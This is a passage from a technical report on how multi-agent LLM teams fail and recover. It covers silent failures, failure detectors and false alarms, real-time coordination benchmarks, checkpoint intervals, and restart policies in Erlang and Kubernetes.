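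The flat layout hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of flat runs and 17.6% of sequential runs in a matched comparison. Because flat teams failed less often overall, silent failures made up 51.6% of their failures, compared with 18.6% for sequential teams. Across 1,408 faulted cases shared by all the teams, switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3–27.0% of failures, while switching models rescued only 0.2–4.5%.

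Zhou and colleagues also tried two protections. Resending messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or arrived twice, but did little when messages were incomplete. Having the team check the evidence and collect it again raised success in those cases from 55.6% to 100%.

Both kinds of protection need a path that the fault hasn't reached. When evidence was altered at the handover, the two together rescued all 18 sequential runs, but they rescued none when the same fault also affected the replacement messages. Even then, the flat layout succeeded in all 18 of its runs because it had a second path. Once the fault reached that path too, none succeeded.

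### One broken part can block many others

Ren and colleagues found a related kind of cascade in finished software. Their teams built ten kinds of web application under ten forms of organisation, and an automated grader checked the results against a list of requirements. The grader could not test some features because they depended on an earlier one that was broken. For example, if users can't log in, the grader can't check whether they can add friends or join a group chat.

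These "prerequisite cascades" accounted for 11.0% of the 1,440 failed checks and appeared in 39% of runs. In one run, a single broken prerequisite made the grader skip up to 14 later checks.

This could happen without any agent crashing. If the agent responsible for the login page finished its work but delivered a faulty page, the features that depended on it scored no better than if the page had been missing. Some of those features may have worked perfectly well themselves. Because fixing the login page can recover many points at once, the system's feedback to the team puts such root causes ahead of minor defects.

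### Why failure catalogues say little about crashes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a classification of failures that many later studies use, including the 95-run study. Six human experts read 150 logs to develop it, and a language model then applied it to 1,642 logs from seven systems. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Common modes include repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%) and disregarding the task's requirements (11.8%).

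None of the 14 failure modes in MAST is an agent crash. The closest are losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and ending too early, but these are symptoms that could each have several causes. Cemri and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and they concentrated on problems that better design and coordination could fix. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that MAST comes from teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace, so some of its modes don't arise when each agent keeps its own records.

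A MAST label is also little help in deciding where to intervene. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, but the original faults in those runs were of five kinds, from invented facts to corrupted handovers between agents.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a strong statistical association between a team's layout and its labelled failures in 851 of the MAST logs. Teams that passed work forward in a fixed order tended to lose information along the way. Teams without a central agent tended to have confusion over roles or agents waiting on each other, and a deadlock check like SyncPlan's can catch the waiting. However, 507 of the 609 logs from these decentralised teams came from runs with deliberately injected faults, so they are less representative of natural failures.

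### Disabling one agent on purpose

An attacker can choose which agent to target, whereas accidents strike agents more or less at random. If a team needs all ten of its agents, an attacker can stop it by disabling the least protected one. If an attack on any given agent has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who tries all ten has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of stopping the team.

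The attacker can also choose when the agent crashes. When the example team has no checkpoints, a random crash destroys an average of 82 minutes of each agent's work, but a crash just before the end destroys nearly four hours. If the attacker can disable the agent again after every restart, the job never finishes.

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked cascading failures eighth in its top ten for agentic applications. Its announcement describes cases in which "false signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". SC Media, a security trade publication, summarises the entry as an initial defect that grows until it affects the whole system. Both descriptions best fit failures that spread through wrong content. A tightly coupled team can also fail because one agent sends no messages, so an attacker who only wants to stop the work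 doesn't need to write a convincing false message or take control of an agent.

Replacing a disabled agent may not help if the replacement runs on the same model and receives the same input, because it may fail in the same way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) warns that agents built on similar models can be vulnerable to the same inputs.

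## Deadlines and telling a slow agent from a lost one

A replacement for a crashed agent is useless if it arrives too late. The team has to notice the crash, decide what to do and carry out the repair before its slack runs out:

detection time + decision time + repair time < slack

Suppose four robots have to load a heavy crate into a goods lift, and the doors will close if the robots start more than ten seconds late. As the lift arrives, one robot's battery dies. The harness detects the failure after four seconds of silence. The orchestrator, a language model, takes three seconds to pick an idle robot as the replacement, and that robot needs five seconds to drive into position. Each step takes well under ten seconds, but together they take twelve, so the doors close with the crate still outside.

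If the developers had chosen the replacement in advance, the team would have avoided the three-second decision and met the deadline with a second to spare. Cutting the harness's wait from four seconds to one would also have saved three seconds, but the harness would then have reacted to any robot that went quiet for a second, including healthy ones.

The time left for recovery also depends on when the team detects the loss. If the battery had died a minute before the lift, a harness that monitored the robots continuously would have had 70 seconds for the whole recovery, but a team that discovered the loss only when it tried to lift the crate would still have had only ten.

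### Heartbeats and timeouts

The usual way to monitor an agent is with heartbeats, short messages that it sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the monitor marks the agent as possibly crashed. Some monitors instead send the agent a probe and wait for a reply.

With a heartbeat every second and a timeout of four seconds after the last one, a crash takes three to four seconds to detect, depending on when it happens between heartbeats. More frequent heartbeats help mainly because they make a shorter timeout practical. Many detectors also adjust the timeout as they run. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes detectors that keep a separate timeout for each machine and adjust it based on that machine's past communication.

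### Why silence cannot prove a crash

Ordinary networks and language models have no guaranteed maximum response time, so whatever timeout the developers choose, a healthy agent may answer just after it expires. If every healthy agent were certain to answer within two seconds, three seconds of silence would prove a crash.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982; journal version 1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of processes that must all agree on one of two values, such as "restart" or "carry on". Messages can take any length of time to arrive, so the processes can't tell a slow member from a lost one. They proved that every protocol for this problem might run forever without a decision, even if only one process is faulty.

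Roughly, the proof depends on the moment when one process's next step would settle an open question. If that process goes silent just then, the others can't safely wait for it, because it may have crashed, or decide without it, because it may only be slow and may already have settled the question the other way.

The theorem rules out guaranteed agreement only for protocols that make no random choices. It doesn't mean that groups usually fail to agree, and solutions exist when delays have a known limit.

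Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, describe a failure detector that gives each process a list, possibly wrong, of the other processes it suspects have crashed. They judge a detector by its completeness (whether crashed processes end up on the list) and its accuracy (whether healthy ones stay off it). A detector needs some of each, since it could be perfectly complete just by listing every process, or perfectly accurate by listing none. Chandra and Toueg proved that processes can reach agreement even with detectors that never stop making mistakes. Some of these detectors work for any number of crashes, while others need a majority of the processes to be healthy.

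These results are of limited help with a deadline. An "eventually perfect" detector, one of the stronger kinds, will at some point suspect every crashed process permanently and no healthy one, but that point may come long after the deadline.

A harness can be more certain that an agent has stopped than silence alone allows. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that an operating system receives a definite signal when an ordinary program crashes, so a harness on the same machine doesn't have to guess. This doesn't help if the whole machine loses power or its connection. A harness can also shut down any agent it suspects before starting a replacement. That prevents two agents from doing the same job, but a false alarm then removes a healthy agent from the team.

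Unlimited message delays also make joint action harder. *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (Gonczarowski, 2012) describes a company whose two servers should both show a customer's change at the same instant. Earlier work had shown that exact simultaneity is impossible under realistic conditions. The company could instead require the servers to show the change within 100 milliseconds of each other, but no protocol can guarantee even that unless message delays are limited.

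### The price of detecting crashes quickly

Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, measured how often failure detectors are wrong. They recorded heartbeats between four machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium for 24 hours per setting, then replayed the recordings to ten detectors and simulated crashes by hiding a machine's messages. They also ran three other detectors live. The table converts their lowest error rates in the replays into the average time between false suspicions of one healthy machine:

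| Detection time allowed | Heartbeat every 10 ms | Heartbeat every 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 16 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 100 ms | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 200 ms | 21 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 500 ms | 2.3 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 2 seconds | 34 minutes | 79 minutes |

Even the best figure, one false alarm every 79 minutes, is poor for a team. If each of ten agents caused false alarms at that rate, the team would have one about every eight minutes. The example team of ten has a real crash only every two hours, so about 15 out of 16 alarms would be false. Agents in a single data centre would probably cause fewer false alarms than machines in three countries.

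A longer timeout reduces these errors but can't eliminate them. In one recording, 99.9% of heartbeats arrived within 67 milliseconds of the one before, but one healthy machine went silent for 219.7 seconds. A team with ten seconds of slack can't wait that long to find out whether an agent has crashed.

No detector was best in every setting. With half a second for detection, the one that most often did best compares the latest delay with a long history, so it reacts quickly to sudden changes while keeping a record of normal delays. One of the detectors run live sends several probes and suspects a machine only if all of them fail. With probes every 10 milliseconds and half a second for detection, it made over 80% fewer false suspicions than the next-best detector, although live runs and replays aren't strictly comparable.

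Some detectors report a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no. This suits teams in which some possible responses are much more disruptive than others. The harness could get a spare agent ready at a low level of suspicion and stop everyone only at a much higher level.

### When thinking looks like a crash

Language-model agents are hard to monitor because their normal response times vary widely. *AGNT2* (2026), which proposes infrastructure for AI agents to trade services, puts the typical response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, but the slowest 1% take at least 5 to 20 seconds. If an agent could send a heartbeat only after its model had finished, a three-second timeout would flag some normal responses as crashes.

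*AGNT2* proposes running a small helper program next to each agent to send its heartbeats. The helper responds within milliseconds even while the model is still working, so a three-second timeout can detect a dead machine or broken connection without treating a slow agent as failed.

But a heartbeat from the helper shows only that the helper is running. The model may be stuck in a loop or waiting for a reply that will never come. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for status messages, therefore has agents report on their health and tasks as well as whether they are running.

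*MeshHeal* (2026) addresses agents that still answer but do worse work than before. One bad result may be chance, so its detector looks for persistently low scores and compares them with the normal variation among healthy agents. The thresholds were set by experiment to balance slow detection against isolating healthy agents. An isolated agent becomes eligible for a new test after every ten tasks, so isolation caused by a false alarm doesn't have to be permanent.

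### How false alarms become a main cause of restarts

*AGNT2* also recommends that anyone who sends a request to a language-model agent set a time limit close to the agent's 99th percentile, the time within which it answers 99% of requests. With that limit, about one answer in a hundred will be late. If a synchronised team treats every late answer as a crash, the errors add up quickly.

If each of ten agents independently exceeds its timeout in 1% of steps, the chance that at least one does so in a given step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

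If every alarm triggers a full restart, Wang and Lu's formula for jobs in discrete steps gives an average of 68 steps to finish this 20-step job, even though no agent crashes. The example team's four-hour job has 240 one-minute steps. The chance of completing all of them without a false alarm is about one in 30 billion, so in practice the team would never finish. The team has a real crash in only one step in 120, so false alarms would cause more than ten times as many restarts as crashes.

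For false alarms to be no more common than crashes, each agent could exceed its timeout in only one step in 1,200. For a 90% chance of no false alarm in the whole job, the limit is about one step in 23,000. The timeout this requires depends on how common very long delays are. Here are the timeouts for an agent that takes two seconds on average, with exponential delays and with the heavy-tailed Pareto delays used earlier (α = 2):

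| False alarms per agent | Timeout, exponential delays | Timeout, Pareto delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 100 | 9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 step in 1,200 | 14 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 1 step in 23,000 | 20 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

When delays are heavy-tailed, a team with half a minute of slack can't detect a crash in time and still keep false alarms as rare as real crashes.

Checking twice can reduce false alarms. If the harness acted only after a second, independent check had also failed, a 1% error rate would fall to 0.01%, and the chance of a false alarm in 20 steps would fall from 87% to 2%. But an agent that was slow at the first check is likely to still be slow at the second, so the real improvement would be smaller. The second check also uses up some of the slack.

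Agents that share a model service also tend to be slow at the same time. If all ten were always late together, only 18% of 20-step runs would have an alarm, but each alarm would look like the loss of the whole team. Restarting all ten agents would put more load on a service that was already slow.

### What happens when the game does not wait

Lateness can ruin a team's performance even if nobody mistakes it for a crash. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a shooting game for models that process both text and images. In its cooperative level, four agents have five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the share of coins collected.

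In the turn-based version, the game waits at every step until all four agents have chosen an action, which is a barrier for the whole team. In the real-time version, the game advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds regardless. An agent that hasn't finished thinking gets a default action, which is to do nothing. The agents can't send each other messages, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. These are average scores over 20 runs:

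| Player | Median response time | Turn-based | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 seconds | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 seconds | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Simple rule-based program | almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited, but in real time it did worse than two much smaller and faster models. A program following fixed rules beat them all. While Gemini chose one action, the game advanced about 13 steps at 250 milliseconds per step and 81 steps at 40 milliseconds per step. An action lasts only one step, and the agent then stands still until its next decision. This probably explains part of the fall from 0.13 to 0.04 between the two speeds, since Gemini took the same number of seconds to decide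 at both.

To separate delay from other differences between models, the researchers added waiting time to Qwen 3.5 27B at 250-millisecond steps. Its cooperative score fell from 0.18 with no added delay to 0.09 with one second and 0.02 with three.

Failures of teamwork don't seem to cause most of the damage, because Gemini's score in a similar single-player level also fell, from 0.93 to 0.16 at 40-millisecond steps. The effect depends heavily on how much slack a task allows. In two other four-agent tests on the same running clock, Gemini's success rate fell only from 45% to 40% in a building game and stayed at 55% in a cooking game. In a matching test of ROAR, it fell from 70% to 5%.

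Under central control, one model saw what all four agents saw and chose all their actions, which made responses slower. Gemini's median response time rose from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds, and that of the small model Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 97 to 187 milliseconds. Central control improved the turn-based scores, but at 40-millisecond steps it gave little or no benefit and sometimes did worse than separate control. An orchestrator that has to replan after a crash faces a similar trade-off, because a better plan doesn't help if making it uses up all the slack.

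ROAR measures lateness but not the loss of an agent. Turrets can kill agents, but the others keep playing. The cooperative level ends when the team has enough coins, all four agents are dead, or time runs out.

### A test that both agents fail together

The two agents in Parekh, McCallum and colleagues' *GPTNT* (2026) depend much more on each other. They play the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which a Defuser can see and handle a bomb but has no instructions, and an Expert has the manual but can't see the bomb. No other agent can replace either one. Both fail if the Defuser makes three mistakes or the timer runs out.

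The timer keeps running while the models generate responses. The software treats any error in a response as a decision to wait. A crashed Expert would therefore look to the Defuser like one that had chosen to wait, while time ran out.

Parekh and colleagues paired each of five models with a copy of itself on ten bombs, each with three or four puzzles, for 34 puzzles in all. No model pair defused a bomb in real time. The five model pairs solved 15 puzzles in total, while the worst of ten human pairs solved 18 on its own. Nine of the human pairs defused at least one bomb.

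Unlike in ROAR, stopping the clock while the models thought didn't make them good at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defused one bomb each, and the other three models still defused none. In real time, GPT-5.2 ran out of time in 90% of its failures and made three mistakes in the other 10%. With the clock stopped, mistakes caused 67% of its failures. On bombs with a single puzzle, stopping the clock raised the average success rate from 9.5% to 24.4%. Time pressure was therefore a serious handicap, but the pairs also had trouble describing the bomb and following the manual.

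Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both benchmarks, so these scores probably underestimate what the best current teams can do.

### When one agent's death ends the attempt for all

*GPTNT* gives each pair only one attempt at each bomb and doesn't eliminate individual agents. The closest match to a team that restarts when one member dies is the puzzle game introduced in *Laser Learning Environment* (Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues, 2024). Coloured agents have to cross a grid to the exits. An agent dies if it enters a laser beam of another colour, but it can safely block a beam of its own colour for the others. If any agent dies, the episode ends for the whole team, with a penalty of one point per death. An agent that steps out of a beam too early can therefore kill a teammate and end the attempt.

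Molinghen and colleagues trained teams of four on the hardest of their six maps, using three learning methods. The agents learned to coordinate their moves around the beams, but at most half of them reached an exit. The researchers attribute this more to the lack of any reward for blocking a beam than to the shared penalty for a death.

*Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026), a later study of the same game, tested five learning methods on maps the agents hadn't seen. Whole teams succeeded in up to 78.8% of attempts when each agent could reach an exit without help, but in at most 0.4% when agents had to help each other. Neither study tried the same maps without the shared ending, so we can't tell from the results how much of the difficulty comes from that ending.

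Other tests continue after some agents die. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), dead agents do nothing and the episode lasts until every agent has died.

The laser game also pauses until its players act. No published test appears to combine a clock that keeps running with a rule that sends the whole team back to the start when one agent is eliminated. In ROAR, with 250-millisecond steps, teams and single players using Qwen 3.5 27B averaged 1.5 deaths per episode, which suggests that such a rule would have ended many of the cooperative games early.

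## Why systems restart the whole team, and what it costs

In the laser game, the rules end the attempt for every agent when one dies. In most other systems, the developers decide what happens after a crash, and for tightly coupled teams they often choose a full restart too.

Systems restart the whole team mainly because it is simple, since the procedure is the same whichever agent failed. The harness doesn't need a record of what the lost agent was doing, which teammates depended on it, or which agents have since acted on its messages. Developers can test that one procedure thoroughly, whereas repairing only what broke in a team of ten could mean handling 1,023 combinations of failed agents.

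A full restart also clears problems from the agents' memory that nobody has found yet. After a crash, some surviving agents may be waiting for a reply that will never come, working from an old price list or flooding a service with retries. A restart doesn't repair shared files or accounts, such as the one that an agent renamed "Alex Turner", and the problems return if the team restarts from a checkpoint that already contains them.

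Finally, a full restart returns all agents to consistent states. At the start of a job, no agent has sent or received anything, so their states can't conflict. Restarting from a shared checkpoint also ensures this if the saved states are consistent with each other.

The price is the healthy agents' work. Without checkpoints, the example team spends an average of 134 agent-hours on a job that needs 40.

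### How restoring one agent can contradict another

Suppose a planner and a builder are designing a machine. The harness saves the planner's state at 10:00 and the builder's at 10:03. At 10:04 the planner tells the builder to use steel, and the builder starts choosing parts. The planner crashes at 10:06, and the harness restores only the planner to its 10:00 state.

The builder now has an instruction that the planner has no record of sending. The planner may choose aluminium the second time and design the rest of the machine around it.

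*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the general rule that if a sender goes back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must go back to a point before it received that message. The builder therefore has to return to 10:03, even though it never failed.

If the builder crashes instead and returns to its state at 10:03, the planner has a record of sending the instruction, but the builder has no record of receiving it. This state is consistent because it also occurs in normal operation whenever a message is in transit. But this message has already been delivered and won't arrive again unless the harness kept a copy. Without a copy, the planner waits for a parts list from a builder that is still waiting for instructions.

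### The domino effect

When agents save their states independently, one rollback can force another, which can force a third. Suppose agents A and B start at minute 0. A saves its state at minutes 10, 30 and 50, and B saves its state at minutes 20 and 40. B sends A messages at minutes 5, 25 and 45, and A sends B messages at minutes 15, 35 and 52. Every message arrives immediately.

A crashes at minute 55. Its last checkpoint is only five minutes old, but restoring it starts a chain:

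| Rollback | Message it undoes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A returns to minute 50 | A's message at 52 | B has received it, so B must go back to 40 |
| B returns to minute 40 | B's message at 45 | A's state at 50 includes it, so A must go back to 30 |
| A returns to minute 30 | A's message at 35 | B's state at 40 includes it, so B must go back to 20 |
| B returns to minute 20 | B's message at 25 | A's state at 30 includes it, so A must go back to 10 |
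| A returns to minute 10 | A's message at 15 | B's state at 20 includes it, so B must go back to the start |
| B returns to the start | B's message at 5 | A's state at 10 includes it, so A must go back to the start |

The agents can't use any of the five checkpoints they have between them, so each loses 55 minutes of work. Saving more often wouldn't necessarily help, because the chain continues as long as each checkpoint includes a message that the other agent sent after its own previous checkpoint.

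Elnozahy and colleagues trace the name "domino effect" to Brian Randell's 1975 paper, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*. Randell's remedy was the "conversation", in which processes save their states on entering, communicate only with each other, and leave together once all of them have passed a check. If one fails the check, they all return to their saved states, and the rollback can't spread any further. But the joint exit adds another barrier, where processes that finish early must wait for the rest.

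### How a coordinated snapshot prevents it

The simplest way to save a consistent state is to stop every agent at a barrier, wait for all messages to arrive, save everyone and continue. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), showed how to do it while the agents keep working, even if they have no shared clock. Their method requires that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent and that none are lost. It uses markers, special messages that have no effect on the work itself:

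1. One agent saves its state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a marker to every teammate that it can message.
2. When an agent receives its first marker, it saves its own state before accepting any more messages from the marker's sender. It then sends markers to its own contacts, again ahead of any other message.
3. After saving its state, each agent records the messages that arrive from each teammate until that teammate's marker arrives. These messages were in transit during the snapshot, so the harness has to deliver them again if it ever restores the team.
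4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker from every teammate that can message it.

The method works because any message sent after the sender saves its state arrives after the marker, and by then the receiver has saved its state too. So no saved state can include a message that was sent after the sender saved its own.

In the example with A and B, suppose A had sent a marker when it saved its state at minute 50. B would have saved its own state as soon as the marker arrived. After the crash at minute 55, both agents would have returned to minute 50 and each lost five minutes of work.

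Chandy and Lamport illustrate the danger of badly timed recording with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the first process while it holds the token, then records the connection after the process has sent the token, the record contains two tokens. In a team of agents, the token might be permission to edit a shared file, and restoring the team from this record would let two agents edit it at once. If the observer records the connection first, the record can miss the token, and both agents would wait for it forever. With markers, the record always contains exactly one token.

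The snapshot may combine states that never existed at the same time, because the agents save at different times. Chandy and Lamport proved that the team could still have passed through that combination if some unrelated events had happened in a different order, so the team can safely resume from it.

A crash during the snapshot leaves it incomplete, so the harness should keep the previous one until the new one is finished.

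### Restart rules in Erlang and Kubernetes

Developers can often choose between full and partial restarts with a single setting. Erlang/OTP, a programming language and set of libraries from the telecoms company Ericsson, has offered this choice since the 1990s. Its programs contain supervisors, processes that start other processes, monitor them and restart them when they stop. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, the current guide, describes three main rules. The last column applies them to a chain of ten processes, started in order, in which the third one crashes:

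| Rule | What the supervisor restarts | Processes restarted |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one (the default) | Only the crashed process | 1 |
| Rest-for-one | The crashed process and all those started after it | 8 |
| One-for-all | Every process it supervises | 10 |

Rest-for-one suits a chain in which later processes depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. It selects which processes to restart only by the order in which they started, so it restarts the wrong ones if that order doesn't match their dependencies.

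The current guide explains what one-for-all does but not when to choose it. An early version, Erlang/OTP's *Supervision Principles*, advised on this. It associated one-for-one with independent processes and one-for-all with processes that depend on each other, which developers can often write as "sets of synchronized, communicating processes".

None of these rules restores lost work. A restarted process begins from its start function, so developers have to write code that saves and reloads its progress.

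Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, offers a similar choice for groups of pods. A pod is its basic unit and holds one or more programs in containers. The LeaderWorkerSet extension manages groups that each have a leader pod and several worker pods. According to Kubernetes' *Failure Handling and Restart Policies*, LeaderWorkerSet by default deletes and recreates the whole group when any pod in it fails or restarts. Kubernetes recommends this for tightly coupled training and for running large models across several machines, where one failure breaks communication among all the pods. Recreating all the pods lets them set up that communication and their shared caches again.

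The alternative setting, "None", restarts only the failed pod. Kubernetes recommends it for loosely coupled workers, or for applications that can reconnect and recover on their own. A Kubernetes overview page describes the group rule, which it calls "all-or-nothing restart", as opt-in. This conflicts with the newer page, so developers would be wise to set the rule explicitly.

A third setting recreates the group only if all its pods have already started. Without this condition, a pod that fails early can reset other pods that are still downloading their software, and a slow group may never finish starting.

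Erlang and LeaderWorkerSet thus have opposite defaults, but the advice for both depends on how tightly the members are coupled.

Restarting doesn't help if the same fault recurs every time, as it probably would when a content filter rejects an orchestrator's request. If a second restart is needed within five seconds, an Erlang supervisor with the default settings stops all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it then handles the failure. Restart limits multiply across levels, like the retries described earlier, so if two levels each allow ten restarts, a faulty process may restart 100 times. LeaderWorkerSet has no limit unless the developers set one. If they do, a group that exceeds it stays down until someone intervenes, while other groups keep running.

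### How often to save a checkpoint

A team that saves checkpoints too rarely loses a lot of work in each crash, but saving too often takes up most of its time. The best interval between checkpoints depends on C, the time a checkpoint takes, and M, the team's mean time between failures.

Suppose the team saves after every T minutes of work. Each minute of work then costs C/T minutes of saving. Crashes come once every M minutes on average and destroy about half an interval each, or T/2, so each minute of work also costs T/(2M) minutes of repeated work:

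extra time per minute of work = C/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives:

T = √(2CM)

Young derived this rule in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) by averaging the lost time over every moment when a failure might occur. Young applied it to an IBM computer with 14.72 hours between failures and 15-second checkpoints, and found a best interval of 21 minutes.

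The example team crashes every 120 minutes. If a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 120), or about 15.5 minutes. At that interval, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work each add about 6.5% to the job's running time.

Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, gives a fuller formula for the expected completion time. It allows for crashes during checkpoints and restarts. With W for the length of the job and R for the restart time, as before, it is:

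expected completion time = M × exp(R/M) × (exp((T + C)/M) − 1) × W/T

The structure resembles the earlier formula for starting over, but the exponential now contains one interval instead of the whole job. For the example team, the results are:

| Time between checkpoints | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.5 hours |
| 5 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| 15.5 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 30 minutes | 5.0 hours |
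| 1 hour | 5.6 hours |
| 2 hours | 7.3 hours |
| No checkpoints | 13.4 hours |

At the best interval, the team spends 48 minutes beyond the four hours of work, with about 15 minutes spent saving, 18 repeating work and 14 restarting. The team still restarts every agent after every crash, but it has much less work to repeat.

The exact interval isn't critical, since anything from 10 to 30 minutes adds less than ten minutes to the best result. Daly also derived a more accurate rule, which gives 14.8 minutes for this team but saves only two more seconds. The extra accuracy matters when the time between crashes is almost as short as the time a checkpoint takes. In Daly's simulations with five-minute checkpoints and a failure every 15 minutes, the simpler model was badly wrong, but the fuller one still matched the results.

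Checkpoints help large teams most. With checkpoints at the best interval for its size, a team of twenty would finish in 5.3 hours on average instead of 59. Doubling the team from ten to twenty adds about half an hour with checkpoints and nearly two days without them.

Shortening the pause for each save also helps. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) points out that C should include only the time when saving holds up the work. Large systems may take several minutes to write a checkpoint in the background but interrupt the work for only a few seconds. If each save interrupted the example team for five seconds instead of a minute, the team should save about every four and a half minutes and would finish in 4.4 hours.

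But checkpoints don't shorten the restart. If restarting took an hour instead of six minutes, the example team would need 7.5 hours on average even with the best checkpoint interval. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest AI training systems are nearing the point where avoiding full restarts matters more than saving work. Quicker restarts are another option. Kubernetes (2026) introduced an experimental feature that restarts all the containers in a pod without deleting and recreating it, although this resets only that pod and not a whole group.

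Young's rule also assumes that failures occur at random and that someone notices them at once. Young admitted that real failures often come in bursts, because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. Late detection is a bigger problem for agents. The shortest of Wu's silent incidents in the personal-assistant system lasted 13 hours, enough time for a team to save about 50 checkpoints at 15.5-minute intervals. Any of them might contain the fault, so a team that kept only the latest few would have none it could safely restore.

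### When the environment cannot be paused or rewound

*Checkpointing à la Young/Daly* (2022) notes that Young's rule was meant for tightly coupled programs that can be interrupted at any time. A scientific calculation can stop while the computer saves it, and all its data can go back to an earlier point together, whereas a factory, an online shop or a live game keeps going.

Pausing may be impossible. In the real-time version of ROAR, the shooting game described earlier, the world can advance every 250 milliseconds. A one-minute checkpoint would leave the agents motionless for 240 steps, a fifth of the five-minute game, and the example team's six-minute restart would take longer than the whole game.

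Rewinding is even harder because some actions can't be undone. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't take back the money it has dispensed. Similarly, if robots have moved a crate since their last checkpoint, restoring that checkpoint doesn't move the crate back, so they may return to its old location and try to lift it again.

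Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, compared what five systems for running AI agents save:

| System | What a checkpoint contains | When the system saves it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | After each task, by default |
| Hermes | Project files | Before changing files or running commands it recognises as destructive |
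| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After changing files or running commands |
| E2B | All files and memory in an isolated environment, including running programs | When the developer's code requests it |

None of these checkpoints includes the outside world, and most leave out part of the agent's state. Cline, for example, lets a user restore the files, the task history or both. Suppose an agent fixes a file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If the user then restores only the files, the agent has the faulty version but still has the test record from the fixed one, so it may deliver the faulty file without testing it again. Wu and colleagues replayed 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems and found that recovery failures of this general kind were common.

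Actions taken after the last checkpoint also cause problems, because the restored agent has no record of them but their effects remain. If an agent pays an invoice and crashes before the next checkpoint, the restored agent sees the invoice as approved but unpaid and may pay it again. Wu and colleagues produced such a double payment in LangGraph. Similarly, if an agent requests a new password for a cloud service and crashes before recording it, the restored agent will request another, and the first will stay active with nobody managing it.

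One precaution is to save a consistent state just before every irreversible action, so that a restart never takes the team back to a point from which it might act differently. These checkpoints can add a lot of time. If the example team took such an action once a minute, with a one-minute checkpoint before each, the job would take about 8.5 hours. Logging messages can reduce the number of checkpoints needed. Even then, an agent that crashes straight after acting can't tell from its checkpoint whether the action went through. It has to query the outside service or repeat the request under its original identifier.

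These difficulties disappear in a simulator or turn-based game if the harness can save and restore the world along with the agents. The four miners would then return to their places beside the ore and try again. If the harness can save only the agents and the game sends them back to the entrance, they keep their plan and their knowledge of the map but have to make the whole journey again.

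## Restarting only the agent that failed

A partial restart spares the healthy agents' work, but the failed agent has to rejoin a team that has moved on without it. The harness takes it through five steps:

1. Isolate the agent. The harness shuts it down, in case it was only slow, and withdraws its locks, task claims and access rights.
2. Hold its messages, or redirect them to a teammate that can deal with them. The senders get a notice to wait, because ordinary communication software would report that the messages were undeliverable.
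3. Restore the agent's last checkpoint.
4. Replay everything the agent received between the checkpoint and the crash, in the original order, and then deliver the held messages.
5. Readmit the agent at a safe point, such as the next barrier, after checking that its state fits with the others'.

The fourth step largely determines whether the other agents can keep their work.

### How message logging works

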